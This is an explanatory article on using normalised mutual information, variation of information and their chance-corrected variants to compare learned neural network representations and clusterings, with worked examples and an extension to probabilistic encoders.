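# Comparing learned representations with normalised mutual information and variation of information

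## Learned representations and the problem of comparing them

Normalised mutual information (NMI) and variation of information (VI) measure how closely two groupings of the same items agree. Researchers who cluster data have used both since the early 2000s, for instance to check whether two algorithms divide a collection of photographs in the same way. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used them to test whether two neural networks, two parts of one network, or a network and a set of human labels carry the same information about a dataset.

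A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous list into a new one until the network produces an output. A *representation* is the internal list that a trained network produces for an input at a chosen point. The part of the network up to that point is the *encoder*, and the space in which the representations lie is the *latent space*. The latent space usually has far fewer dimensions than the input. For example, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and a small image model may reduce it to ten.

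Most encoders are deterministic, so they always map the same photograph to the same point in the latent space. A probabilistic encoder instead maps each input to a probability distribution over that space, called the input's *posterior*, and passes a point drawn at random from it to the rest of the network. Two passes of the same photograph therefore give slightly different points. Where the posteriors of two photographs overlap, a point could have come from either one, and later stages of the network cannot determine which with certainty. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, cover both kinds of encoder by defining a representation as any stochastic function of the input. A deterministic encoder is the special case that puts all the probability on one point for each input.

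### Why researchers compare representations

Interpretability researchers study the insides of trained networks to explain, predict and control their behaviour. Much of this work looks at one model at a time, so its value depends on whether findings about one network hold for others. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of the claim that they do. Weak universality is the claim that similar features and circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a task) recur in different models. Strong universality is the claim that the representations themselves converge on one shared form. They find good support for the weak version and less for the strong one, whose evidence comes mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. If only the weak version is true, even a complete account of one model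 may fail for another.

The same doubt arises within a single design, because training starts from random weights and runs with different starting weights may not learn the same internal representations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) looked for neurons whose activations correlate highly across five GPT-2 language models trained from scratch. Over 80% of the neurons that met this test at one stage of training still met it at later stages. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studied a two-layer network and a language model with 70 million parameters, found that two runs learn the same features only up to a rotation of the space. A direction that is meaningful in one run may therefore mean nothing in the other until the right rotation aligns the two spaces. Whether two runs count as having learned the same thing depends partly on which differences the score ignores.

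Comparing outputs would be easier than comparing representations, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can give almost identical output probabilities even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's representations into the other's. They start with a classifier whose inputs form one cluster per label, then construct a second model in which the clusters and the vectors used to score each label are in different places. As the vectors in both models grow longer, each model puts nearly all its probability on the same label, so the gap between their outputs shrinks towards zero while the clusters stay where they are. Some networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, also had very different representations despite performing about equally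 well.

Researchers also want to know whether a network's internal distinctions match the ones people draw. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) broke the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and measured how consistently each one recurred across models. The dimensions that recurred most were also the easiest for people to interpret, and they predicted people's similarity judgements better than dimensions found in only a few models.

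### Geometric scores

The usual tools for these comparisons are geometric and compare which inputs lie near each other. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, a researcher records the responses of a brain region or a model to a set of stimuli, tabulates the distance between every pair of responses, and compares the table with that of another brain or model, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, uses tables of inner products instead. Let X and Y hold two networks' activations for the same inputs, one input per row, with the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version is then CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖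 is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either space does not change it. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting points and checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the corresponding layer. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression, the best of the older methods. However, both RSA and CKA normally treat a representation as a set of points. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024) object in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* that, with a probabilistic encoder, this keeps the centre of each posterior but discards its spread.

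### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory allows a comparison that does not depend on distances or angles. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about the value of a variable U. In bits, H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u). A variable with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the value. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is given by I(U;V) = H(U) + H(V) − H(U,V), where H(U,V) is the entropy of the pair.

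Take four pictures, all equally likely, and three ways of sorting them:

| Picture | U: colour | V: vehicle | W: is it the red car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | red | car | yes |
| red van | red | van | no |
| blue car | blue | car | no |
| blue van | blue | van | no |

The dataset has 2 bits of entropy. U and V carry 1 bit each and share no information, because both vehicles are still equally likely once the colour is known. W separates one picture from the other three and carries 0.81 bits. The pair (U, W) has three possible outcomes, with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. U and W therefore share 1 + 0.81 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits.

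When an encoder is noisy, some of the entropy in its output is not information about the picture. Suppose an encoder reports the colour but gets it wrong at random one time in ten. Its output still has 1 bit of entropy, but only 0.53 bits are information about the picture. The other 0.47 bits are uncertainty that would remain even for someone looking at the picture.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides the information two representations share by an average of the information each one carries. Variation of information (VI) is the number of bits they do not share. Renaming the groups does not change either score, and neither does any reversible bending or stretching of a latent space.

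### The obstacle with deterministic encoders

Because NMI and VI ignore geometry, they cannot distinguish between ordinary networks that keep every input distinct. Suppose a deterministic encoder gives each image in a dataset of 4,096 its own point, however close to its neighbours. The point is in principle enough to identify the image, so the representation carries all log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of the dataset's entropy. A second encoder that also keeps the images distinct carries the same 12 bits, so NMI is 1 and VI is 0, whatever either network has learned.

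Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh and sigmoid, keeps every item of a finite dataset distinct for almost all choices of weights. The mutual information between input and layer is then a constant that does not depend on the weights. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. Narrower layers do not help, because a single real number can encode arbitrarily fine variations. An untrained network with random weights would therefore also get a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues dismissed mutual information as a way of comparing representations partly for a similar reason, since any two layers of a fully invertible network share the entire entropy of the input.

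A researcher can get around the obstacle by using the noise that a probabilistic encoder already has, or by clustering the activations of a deterministic encoder before measuring anything. Both approaches appear in the following sections.

### Using the encoder's own noise: the VAE and the β-VAE

When posteriors overlap, the information a representation carries can be less than the dataset's entropy, by an amount that depends on which inputs the model has learned to distinguish. This works only if the noise is part of the model. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden neuron of a network that classified handwritten digits, both during and after training. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the network made about 51 errors on the validation images, compared with 50 without noise. At 0.5, it made about 2,200. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger,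 2020) shows that when an analyst adds noise only for measurement, the result depends on how large the noise is relative to the spacing of the points.

The standard model with noise of its own is the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It has an encoder and a decoder. For each latent dimension, or *channel*, the encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ from the input. The model draws ε from a standard bell curve and sets z = μ + σε, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the resulting values. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, write the quantity that training maximises as

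E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input x from the sampled z. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior q(z|x) departs from a fixed *prior* p(z), usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every channel. Setting β = 1 gives the original VAE. In a *β-VAE*, the researcher chooses β, usually above 1. This family of models is still in use. For example, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) treats the β-VAE as a special case of a broader objective.

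For one channel and one input, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every input, the penalty is zero and the channel transmits nothing, since all inputs have the same posterior. An input with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 is easy to distinguish from such inputs, and its penalty is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Averaged over the dataset, the penalty is an upper bound on the information that the channels transmit per input. A model can reduce it only by pulling the means together or widening the posteriors, and either change makes the posteriors overlap more. Raising β gives the penalty more weight, so the model loses distinctions that do little for reconstruction and transmits less information.

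There is a pattern to which distinctions are lost first. Burgess and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a set of images of white shapes on black that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. They gave a simplified model the true values of these factors and slowly raised how much information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. In a separate test, on images of a single blob in varying places, an ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four channels, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. This tidier arrangement, in which each channel follows one factor of variation, is called *disentanglement*, and it is the main reason people train β-VAEs.

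The value of β does not by itself determine how much information the latent space transmits. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) trained a VAE with a very flexible decoder on artificial data whose true hidden variable shared 0.5 nats with the observations. The model reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, yet its latent space transmitted only 0.0002 nats, because the decoder could model the data without it. The information therefore has to be measured in the trained model. Noise does not guarantee that the obstacle disappears either, since the posteriors may be too narrow to overlap. On cars3d, a set of almost 18,000 car images, Murphy and colleagues found that most of the latent spaces they examined carried the full entropy of the dataset, which made their information content "trivially similar".

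### Clustering the activations first

Most large networks, including language models, have deterministic layers and therefore offer no posteriors. A researcher can instead discard detail deliberately by running a clustering algorithm on the activations and replacing each input's point with the number of its cluster. The result is a *hard partition*, in which each input belongs to exactly one group. NMI and VI were first made for partitions of this kind. After clustering, the scores can detect that two networks group the inputs differently, even if both networks keep every input distinct.

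In the late 2010s, several groups tracked the information between a network's input and its hidden layers during training, and some reported a long decline. They estimated this information by dividing each neuron's range into bins and counting how many inputs fell into each combination of bins. In the deterministic networks they studied, the true value cannot decline. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned estimates had instead tracked how tightly the representations of inputs from the same class cluster together. That is a real property of a network and worth comparing, but the estimate depends on the width of the bins. Geiger illustrates this with 512 inputs that a network has gathered into four tight, equally large clusters. Bins wider than the spacing within a cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters can give an estimate of 2 bits. Much wider bins give almost 0 bits,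 and very narrow ones give close to 9 bits, the entropy of the whole dataset. A researcher using a clustering algorithm with an adjustable number of clusters must likewise choose how finely to group the representations.

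## The two scores for hard partitions, and their known biases

NMI and VI are both computed from a table of counts called the *contingency table*. Suppose eight photographs show two cats, two dogs, two cars and two vans. Partition U separates the animals from the vehicles, and partition V has one group for each of the four kinds. The table has a row for each group of U and a column for each group of V, and each cell holds the number of items that belong to both groups.

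| | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Vans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Vehicles | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Dividing every count by eight turns the table into probabilities. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) describes the underlying experiment as picking one item at random and recording its group in each partition. The row totals give H(U) = 1 bit and the column totals give H(V) = 2 bits. Four cells are occupied, each with probability ¼, so H(U,V) is also 2 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 bit, which is all of U's entropy and half of V's.

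### Normalised mutual information

A figure in bits is hard to judge without knowing how many bits there were to share. Strehl and Ghosh (2002), in *Cluster Ensembles*, met this problem when they tried to merge several partitions of the same items into one consensus partition without going back to the underlying data. One motivation was a retailer that already had several segmentations of its customers and did not want to throw them away. Strehl and Ghosh looked for the consensus that shared the most information, on average, with the existing partitions, and they needed a common scale for it. They chose

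NMI(U,V) = I(U;V) / √(H(U) H(V)).

Mutual information cannot exceed either entropy, so the score lies between 0, for independent partitions, and 1, for identical ones. Strehl and Ghosh preferred the geometric mean because a variable's entropy is its mutual information with itself, H(U) = I(U;U). The formula then has the same form as the cosine between two vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett keep this form in their extension to overlapping groups.

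Other denominators also keep the score between 0 and 1. For the eight photographs, NMI is 0.71 with the geometric mean of the entropies, 0.67 with the arithmetic mean, 0.50 with the larger entropy and 1 with the smaller one. Published values often depend on the software's default. In the widely used Python library scikit-learn, *normalized_mutual_info_score* now divides by the arithmetic mean by default, while an older version always used the geometric mean. Two papers can therefore report different NMI values for the same pair of partitions without either being wrong.

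### Variation of information

VI measures what the partitions do not share:

VI(U,V) = H(U|V) + H(V|U).

Here H(U|V) = H(U,V) − H(V) is the uncertainty about U that remains once V is known. Anyone who knows that a photograph shows a dog also knows it shows an animal, so H(U|V) = 0. Someone who knows only that it shows an animal still has to choose between cat and dog, so H(V|U) = 1 bit. VI is therefore 1 bit. Substituting the definition of mutual information gives VI = H(U) + H(V) − 2I(U;V). Marina Meilă proposed the measure for comparing clusterings in 2003. Claude Shannon had described the same distance in 1953, and James Crutchfield described it again in 1990.

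VI is a *metric*, meaning that it behaves like an ordinary distance. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when each partition determines the other, which makes them identical apart from the names of their groups. It also satisfies the triangle inequality: going from U to W by way of V is never shorter than going directly. The proof takes one line:

H(U|W) ≤ H(U,V|W) = H(V|W) + H(U|V,W) ≤ H(V|W) + H(U|V).

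The first step holds because a pair of variables is at least as uncertain as either member. The last step holds because conditioning on another variable cannot raise uncertainty on average. Swapping U and W gives a matching inequality for H(W|U), and adding the two inequalities gives VI(U,W) ≤ VI(U,V) + VI(V,W).

Mutual information is not a metric, although Strehl and Ghosh write that it is. The distance between two identical partitions should be zero, but their mutual information equals their full entropy. Subtracting NMI from 1 does not produce a metric either, at least with the geometric mean, because the result can violate the triangle inequality. In the earlier example of red and blue cars and vans, the partitions by colour and by vehicle share no information, so 1 − NMI between them is 1. Each has an NMI of 0.71 with the partition that keeps all four pictures apart, so going through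 that third partition gives a total distance of only 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.59 (before rounding). With VI, the two legs are 1 bit each and the direct distance is 2 bits, so the indirect route is no shorter.

The drawback of VI is that it has no fixed upper limit, since it can reach log₂ n bits for n items, or 3 bits for eight photographs. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, warn that a VI of 0.3 may not be a better result than a VI of 0.5 if the two comparisons have different limits. VI also gives the same weight to information that a candidate grouping lacks and to detail that it adds. A single group of all eight photographs is 1 bit away from U, and so is V, even though V determines U completely and the single group gives no information about it.

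### Credit for splitting too finely

An algorithm that puts every photograph in its own group has found nothing, since it would do the same with any eight items. Yet the mutual information with U is still 1 bit, because each group contains either one animal or one vehicle. The entropy of this grouping is 3 bits, so NMI with the geometric mean is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. The same problem arises with deterministic encoders that keep every image distinct.

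The table below compares U with three candidates: V, the single items, and a nearly correct grouping that puts one animal among the vehicles.

| Candidate | I (bits) | VI (bits) | NMI, geometric mean | NMI, arithmetic mean | NMI, larger entropy | NMI, smaller entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (four pairs) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| One animal misplaced | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
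| Eight single items | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |

With the geometric mean, the eight single items score slightly higher than the grouping with one mistake. The arithmetic mean reverses that order. Dividing by the larger entropy ranks the grouping with one mistake first, ahead of V, and dividing by the smaller entropy gives the single items a perfect score. VI does better in this example because it places the single items furthest from U.

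The problem also occurs outside extreme cases. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* proves that NMI is biased and finds that the bias is especially strong when an algorithm returns more groups than the true partition has.

### Correcting for chance

Random groupings also score above zero on NMI. Vinh and colleagues took sets of 30, 100, 500 and 2,000 items, each with a fixed "true" partition of between 5 and 25 groups. For each possible number of groups K, they generated 10,000 groupings by assigning every item at random and averaged their NMI with the true partition. The average rose steadily with K, most visibly when there were few items per group. A random grouping into seven clusters would therefore tend to score higher than one into three, although neither contains any information about the true partition.

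Random groupings score above zero on average because mutual information cannot be negative. In a finite sample, a random grouping almost never overlaps with the true groups exactly as independence predicts, and any deviation counts as shared information. For large samples, the average excess is roughly (R − 1)(C − 1)/(2n) nats, where R and C are the numbers of groups and n is the number of items. With 5 true groups and 10 random ones, that is about 0.03 bits for 1,000 items and about 0.3 bits for 100.

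Vinh and colleagues remove this excess by subtracting the average that chance would produce. They use the *permutation model*, which keeps the size of every group in both partitions and shuffles the items among the groups. If group i of U has aᵢ items and group j of V has bⱼ, the number n that they share after a shuffle follows the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the odds of drawing n aces in a hand of cards. The expected mutual information is

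E[I] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₙ (n/N) log₂(N·n / (aᵢbⱼ)) · P(n),

where N is the total number of items. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) is then

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (√(H(U)H(V)) − E[I]).

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 1 for identical partitions, 0 when two partitions agree as much as shuffled ones do on average, and negative when they agree less than that. As with NMI, another type of mean can replace the geometric mean.

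The expected value for V is easy to find without the formula. After a shuffle, the two photographs in a pair come from the same half of U with probability 3/7, since three of the seven possible partners for any photograph are from its own half. A matching pair gives 1 bit of information about whether its photographs show animals or vehicles, and a mixed pair gives none, so the expected mutual information is 3/7 = 0.43 bits. AMI is therefore (1 − 0.43)/(1.41 − 0.43) = 0.58, compared with an NMI of 0.71. When every item has its own group, every shuffle yields 1 bit, so E[I] equals I and AMI is exactly 0. The grouping with one misplaced animal scores 0.50, so the correction puts the three candidates in a sensible order.

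Vinh and colleagues repeated their random-grouping experiment with AMI. The averages stayed within about 0.006 of zero for 30 items and within about 0.0001 for 2,000, whatever the number of groups. They also found that applying the correction to VI gives nothing new, because adjusted VI, rescaled so that 1 means identical and 0 means chance, equals AMI with the arithmetic mean. In the example, the VI expected by chance is 2.14 bits and the actual VI is 1 bit, so both scores are (2.14 − 1)/2.14 = 0.53. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010) followed this with a broader study of information-theoretic scores. The correction matters most when groups are small. One of their examples is gene-expression data, where a cluster may contain only five to seven samples.

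Even a score that averages zero for random groupings can favour some numbers of groups over others. If random scores vary more for one number of groups than for another, a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring grouping will pick the more variable kind more often. Klede, Altstidl and colleagues call this "type II" bias and report that AMI has it, as does the adjusted Rand index, which similarly corrects a score that counts the pairs of items both partitions put together or both keep apart. They propose a replacement based on p-values, which measure how rarely a random grouping would score as well. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend AMI when the reference groups are unequal and some are small, and the adjusted Rand index when they are large and equal in size.

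### Which random groupings to compare with

Any correction for chance depends on what counts as a random grouping. The permutation model fixes both the number and the sizes of the groups, but many clustering algorithms do not fix both. K-means, the most common, takes the number of clusters from the user and assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, so the sizes can vary greatly from run to run. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, therefore argue that the permutation model gives a misleading baseline for k-means. They derive corrections for two alternatives, one in which every grouping with the same number of groups is equally likely, and one in which every possible grouping is equally likely, whatever the number of groups.

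This choice can reverse the result for single items. Averaged over all 4,140 ways to sort eight items into groups, the information shared with U is 0.43 bits. The partition into single items shares 1 bit, so it scores above chance against this baseline, but exactly 0 under the permutation model. The permutation model gives the intuitive result here because its baseline has the same number and sizes of groups, so matching them does not raise the score. This can also be a drawback, because finding the right number or sizes of groups may be part of what an algorithm has achieved.

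Gates and Ahn also separate comparisons in which both partitions could vary from those in which one is a fixed reference, such as a set of human labels. For a fixed reference, they recommend drawing only the candidate at random. This distinction makes no difference under the permutation model, but it does under the other two. They tested the corrections on artificial data, k-means clusterings of handwritten digits and gene-expression data, and found that the choice of random model could greatly change which pairs of clusterings ranked as most similar. The same issue arises when comparing two clusterings of neural activations, because an AMI value is relative to a baseline, which is usually the software's default.

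### The cost of the contingency table

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace mutual information's bias towards overly fine partitions to a term that the usual formula omits. They interpret mutual information as the number of bits a sender saves when transmitting the true partition to a receiver who already knows the candidate partition.

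If the receiver doesn't know the candidate, the sender transmits the number of true groups, their sizes, and then which sorting with those sizes is correct. For U there are 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 such sortings, so the last step takes log₂ 70 ≈ 6.1 bits. If the receiver knows the candidate, the sender transmits the contingency table instead of the sizes, and then which sorting that fits the table is correct. When the candidate is V, only one sorting fits, so the last step takes no bits.

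Ordinary mutual information counts only the bits saved in the final step. The standard formula approximates this saving for large n, so it gives 8 × 1 = 8 bits here, although the exact count is 6.1. Mutual information leaves out the bits needed to send the table, which are usually few when there are many items and few groups. But when each of the eight photographs is in its own group, the table has a column for every photograph, with a 1 in either the animal row or the vehicle row. Sending the table then amounts to sending U, so the receiver gains nothing from the candidate.

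*Reduced mutual information* accounts for the information needed to send the contingency table, which standard mutual information leaves out. *Improved mutual information measure for clustering, classification, and community detection* (Newman, Cantwell and Young, 2020) introduced it with a code that treats all tables with the right row and column totals as equally likely. This code makes the messages for good matches longer than necessary, because their tables are atypical in having mostly zero cells. The version that Jerdee and colleagues now recommend uses a code with an adjustable parameter, from *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024). At one extreme of the parameter, the code favours tables in which the true groups appear in equal shares in every column. At the other, it allows only columns with a single occupied cell, so the sender only has to state which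 cell that is.

Transmitting U for the eight photographs without a candidate takes 8 bits for the sizes and the sorting together, or one bit per photograph. (Stating the number of groups takes the same number of bits with or without a candidate, so it cancels.) If the receiver knows the four pairs of V, the sender needs one bit per pair to mark it as animals or vehicles, and saves 4 bits. If the receiver knows the two groups of U but not which is which, the sender needs 2 bits and saves 6. If the candidate puts each photograph in its own group, the sender needs 8 bits and saves nothing.

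AMI is closely related to this. Jerdee and colleagues point out that the expected mutual information it subtracts equals the average information needed to send the table, with all sortings that have the given group sizes weighted equally. Most of those sortings have tables with fairly even entries, because there are many more ways to mix groups than to keep them apart. Real candidates tend to resemble the truth at least a little, so this average is a poor estimate of the information needed to send their tables.

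### A normaliser that depends on the candidate

Jerdee and colleagues' second complaint is that all the usual versions of NMI divide by a quantity that can change with the candidate. The division is meant only to put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can also reorder candidates that are being compared with the same true partition. Dividing by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies, rather than by the entropy of the truth alone, multiplies the score by H(g) / ½[H(g) + H(c)], where g is the truth and c the candidate. This factor is 0.67 for V and 0.50 for the single items.

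Their remedy is to divide by what the truth shares with itself:

NMI(c;g) = I(c;g) / I(g;g).

The denominator is then the same for every candidate. Jerdee and colleagues state that this is the only normalisation that gives a perfect match a score of 1 and never changes which candidate scores best. It also makes the score *asymmetric*, meaning that swapping the candidate and the truth can change it. They regard this as an advantage when one partition is a finer version of the other, as when people are grouped by town and by country, because the town determines the country but not the reverse. They accept that a symmetric score may be preferable when neither partition is the truth, and some methods for plotting or embedding a collection of partitions require one. Comparisons between two neural networks usually involve no true partition, whereas the asymmetric score is better suited to comparisons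 with human labels.

The two corrections are needed together, because if a researcher changes only the denominator and keeps ordinary mutual information, V and the eight single items both get a perfect score against U. *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* shows the same failure with three true groups cut into equal subgroups. Without the correction for encoding the contingency table, the score is 1 however small the subgroups are. The usual denominator partly hides this problem because it includes the candidate's entropy, which happens to penalise fine groupings.

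With both corrections, V scores 4/6 = 0.67 and the single items score 0. The grouping with one misplaced animal saves only about 1.1 bits and scores 0.19, far below its AMI of 0.50. With so few items, describing the exception takes up most of the bits the candidate saves. For a fixed number of groups, this overhead grows much more slowly than the number of items, so with thousands of items the reduced score would be close to the ordinary one. Still, this small example shows that two scores designed to remove the same bias can give quite different values for the same candidate.

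### Tests on networks with known communities

Jerdee and colleagues tested whether these biases affect practical conclusions in *community detection*, the task of finding groups of densely connected nodes in a network, such as a web of friendships. They generated networks with known communities using the standard Lancichinetti–Fortunato–Radicchi (LFR) model. The networks had 200 to 51,200 nodes, with an average of 20 connections per node and at least 20 nodes per community. They varied the mixing parameter μ, the share of connections that run between communities, from 0.2 to 0.8. Higher values make the communities harder to find.

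They ran six detection algorithms and scored the results with six measures: ordinary, adjusted and reduced mutual information, each with a symmetric and an asymmetric denominator. For the main comparison they kept the three best performers. One was InfoMap, which looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of a random walk on the network. The other two were versions of modularity maximisation, which looks for groups with more internal connections than chance would produce. One version set the resolution parameter γ to 1, the standard value, and the other set it to 10, which favours smaller groups.

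InfoMap scored highest on all six measures for large networks with clear communities. Elsewhere, the winner depended on the measure. Modularity with γ = 10 mostly scored highest under standard NMI, whereas γ = 1 did under asymmetric reduced mutual information. The number of groups each algorithm found helps show which ranking is more plausible. On networks of 3,200 nodes, InfoMap found about the right number until μ reached roughly 0.5, after which it put every node in one group. Modularity with γ = 1 found too few groups, but γ = 10 was much further off, finding too many. When mixing was so strong that no algorithm should be able to recover the communities, most measures gave negative scores, but standard NMI still gave γ = 10 a high one. Ordinary mutual information with the asymmetric denominator did even worse than standard NMI, almost never scoring γ = 1 above γ = 10.

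Adjusted mutual information (AMI) and reduced mutual information gave fairly similar results, although AMI showed more structure at high mixing. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from correcting for the number of groups at all, and the choice between these two corrections mattered less. The tests alone cannot establish that the reduced score is right, because there is no independent measure of how good a grouping is. Jerdee and colleagues rest their case mainly on the theory. The failure of standard NMI at high mixing is harder to dispute, since it rewarded an algorithm for groups unrelated to the real ones.

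### Objections to the corrected scores

The normalised reduced score can exceed its intended maximum of 1. In *Question about normalized RMI*, a 2025 thread on the support forum of graph-tool, a network analysis package, a user reported a value of 2.4 for two partitions. A reply attributed this to the score's definition with a symmetric denominator, and said the software was correct. Dividing asymmetrically reduces the problem, but values above 1 remain possible in principle. The documentation of graph-tool's *reduced_mutual_information* therefore calls the result "pseudo-normalized". The package uses the 2020 definition, in which the table for a perfect match takes a lot of information to describe and the denominator can become very small. The newer encoding describes that table with little information, which should make values above 1 rarer.

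*Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) makes the more general objection that AMI and reduced mutual information lose the plain meaning of ordinary mutual information by transforming it. An NMI of 0.5 with the larger entropy as denominator means that the partitions share half of the information in the more detailed one. An AMI of 0.5 means that they are halfway between the average for shuffled groupings and a perfect match, so its meaning changes with the group sizes. For a researcher who wants to know how many bits two representations share, the uncorrected quantities are easier to interpret, provided that each group has many items and the number of groups differs little between comparisons.

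## Extending the scores to representations that overlap

A probabilistic encoder does not produce a hard partition, because its posteriors overlap and a single latent point can come from several inputs. Murphy and colleagues extend NMI and VI to this case by treating the encoder's output as a soft clustering, in which an item can belong partly to several clusters. Every point u in the latent space is a cluster, and the posterior p(u|x) gives the share of input x that belongs to it. A VAE has infinitely many such clusters, but the principle is the same as for a finite number.

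In this example, four inputs are equally likely, and a soft clustering V splits each one evenly between two neighbouring clusters on a ring. Two hard partitions of the same inputs, U and W, serve as comparisons.

| Input | V: cluster 1 | V: cluster 2 | V: cluster 3 | V: cluster 4 | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ab | ad |
| b | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ab | bc |
| c | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | cd | bc |
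| d | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | cd | ad |

Anyone who sees cluster 1 knows that the input was a or d. Each cluster narrows the four possible inputs to two, so V transmits 1 bit about the input X.

A comparison of two soft clusterings still starts from a contingency table, but the cells now hold products of shares instead of counts:

P(u,v) = Σₓ p(x) p(u|x) p(v|x).

Multiplying the shares assumes that the two encoders add their noise independently once the input is fixed. This holds for two separate VAEs, but two layers of one network may share noise added before both of them. A researcher would then have to take the two draws from separate passes of the same input.

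### Noise in the entropy

The original scores compare the shared information with the entropies H(U) and H(V). For any encoder,

H(U) = I(X;U) + H(U|X),

where H(U|X) is the part that is only noise. In a hard partition this last term is zero, so the entropy is exactly the information about the input. In the ring clustering, the four clusters are equally likely and H(V) is 2 bits, but 1 bit of that is only the coin flip between an input's two clusters.

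The effect is easiest to see when V is compared with an exact copy of itself. Let V and V′ be two independent draws for the same input. They land in the same cluster half the time and in neighbouring clusters the other half. If they were unrelated, they would land in the same cluster only a quarter of the time. From the table, I(V;V′) = 0.5 bits. The original formulas then give an NMI of 0.5/2 = 0.25 and a VI of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 bits, although the two encoders are identical.

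Under earlier scores for *fuzzy* clusterings, where each item's shares sum to one, a fuzzy clustering also scores below 1 against itself. Lei, Bezdek and colleagues, in *Extending Information-Theoretic Validity Indices for Fuzzy Clustering*, compute the mutual information from the same table of products, but they normalise by entropies. They wanted to find the right number of clusters by comparing fuzzy clusterings with a known hard partition. On 25 artificial datasets, dividing by the larger entropy picked the right number about 80% of the time, against 62–72% for several alternatives, including the geometric mean. The low self-scores did not matter for this purpose because the reference was always hard.

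When two trained encoders are compared, it does matter. Murphy and colleagues therefore replace H(U) with I(U;U′), the mutual information between two independent draws from the same encoder for the same input, and do the same for V:

NMI(U,V) = I(U;V) / √(I(U;U′) I(V;V′))

VI(U,V) = I(U;U′) + I(V;V′) − 2I(U;V).

Two copies of an encoder now have an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0, provided the encoder transmits some information about its input. For a hard partition, the second draw always repeats the first, so I(U;U′) = H(U) and both formulas reduce to the original ones.

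For comparing two noisy encoders, I(U;U′) is a fairer replacement for H(U) than I(X;U), the information the encoder transmits. Each draw is a noisy message about the input, and two noisy messages share less information with each other than either shares with the input. I(U;U′) applies the noise twice, as I(U;V) does. With I(X;U) instead, two copies of the ring clustering would score only 0.5/1 = 0.5. Murphy and colleagues present I(U;U′) as a natural choice and do not derive it from a list of requirements, but it follows the reasoning behind the original geometric mean, in which the entropy of a partition is the information it shares with itself.

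The earlier example of an encoder that reports a picture's colour and is wrong one time in ten shows how much the three quantities can differ. Its output has 1 bit of entropy and carries 0.53 bits of information about the picture, while two outputs drawn for the same picture share 0.32 bits. Compared with the true colours, the encoder has an NMI of 0.53/√(1 × 0.32) = 0.94 and a VI of 0.26 bits.

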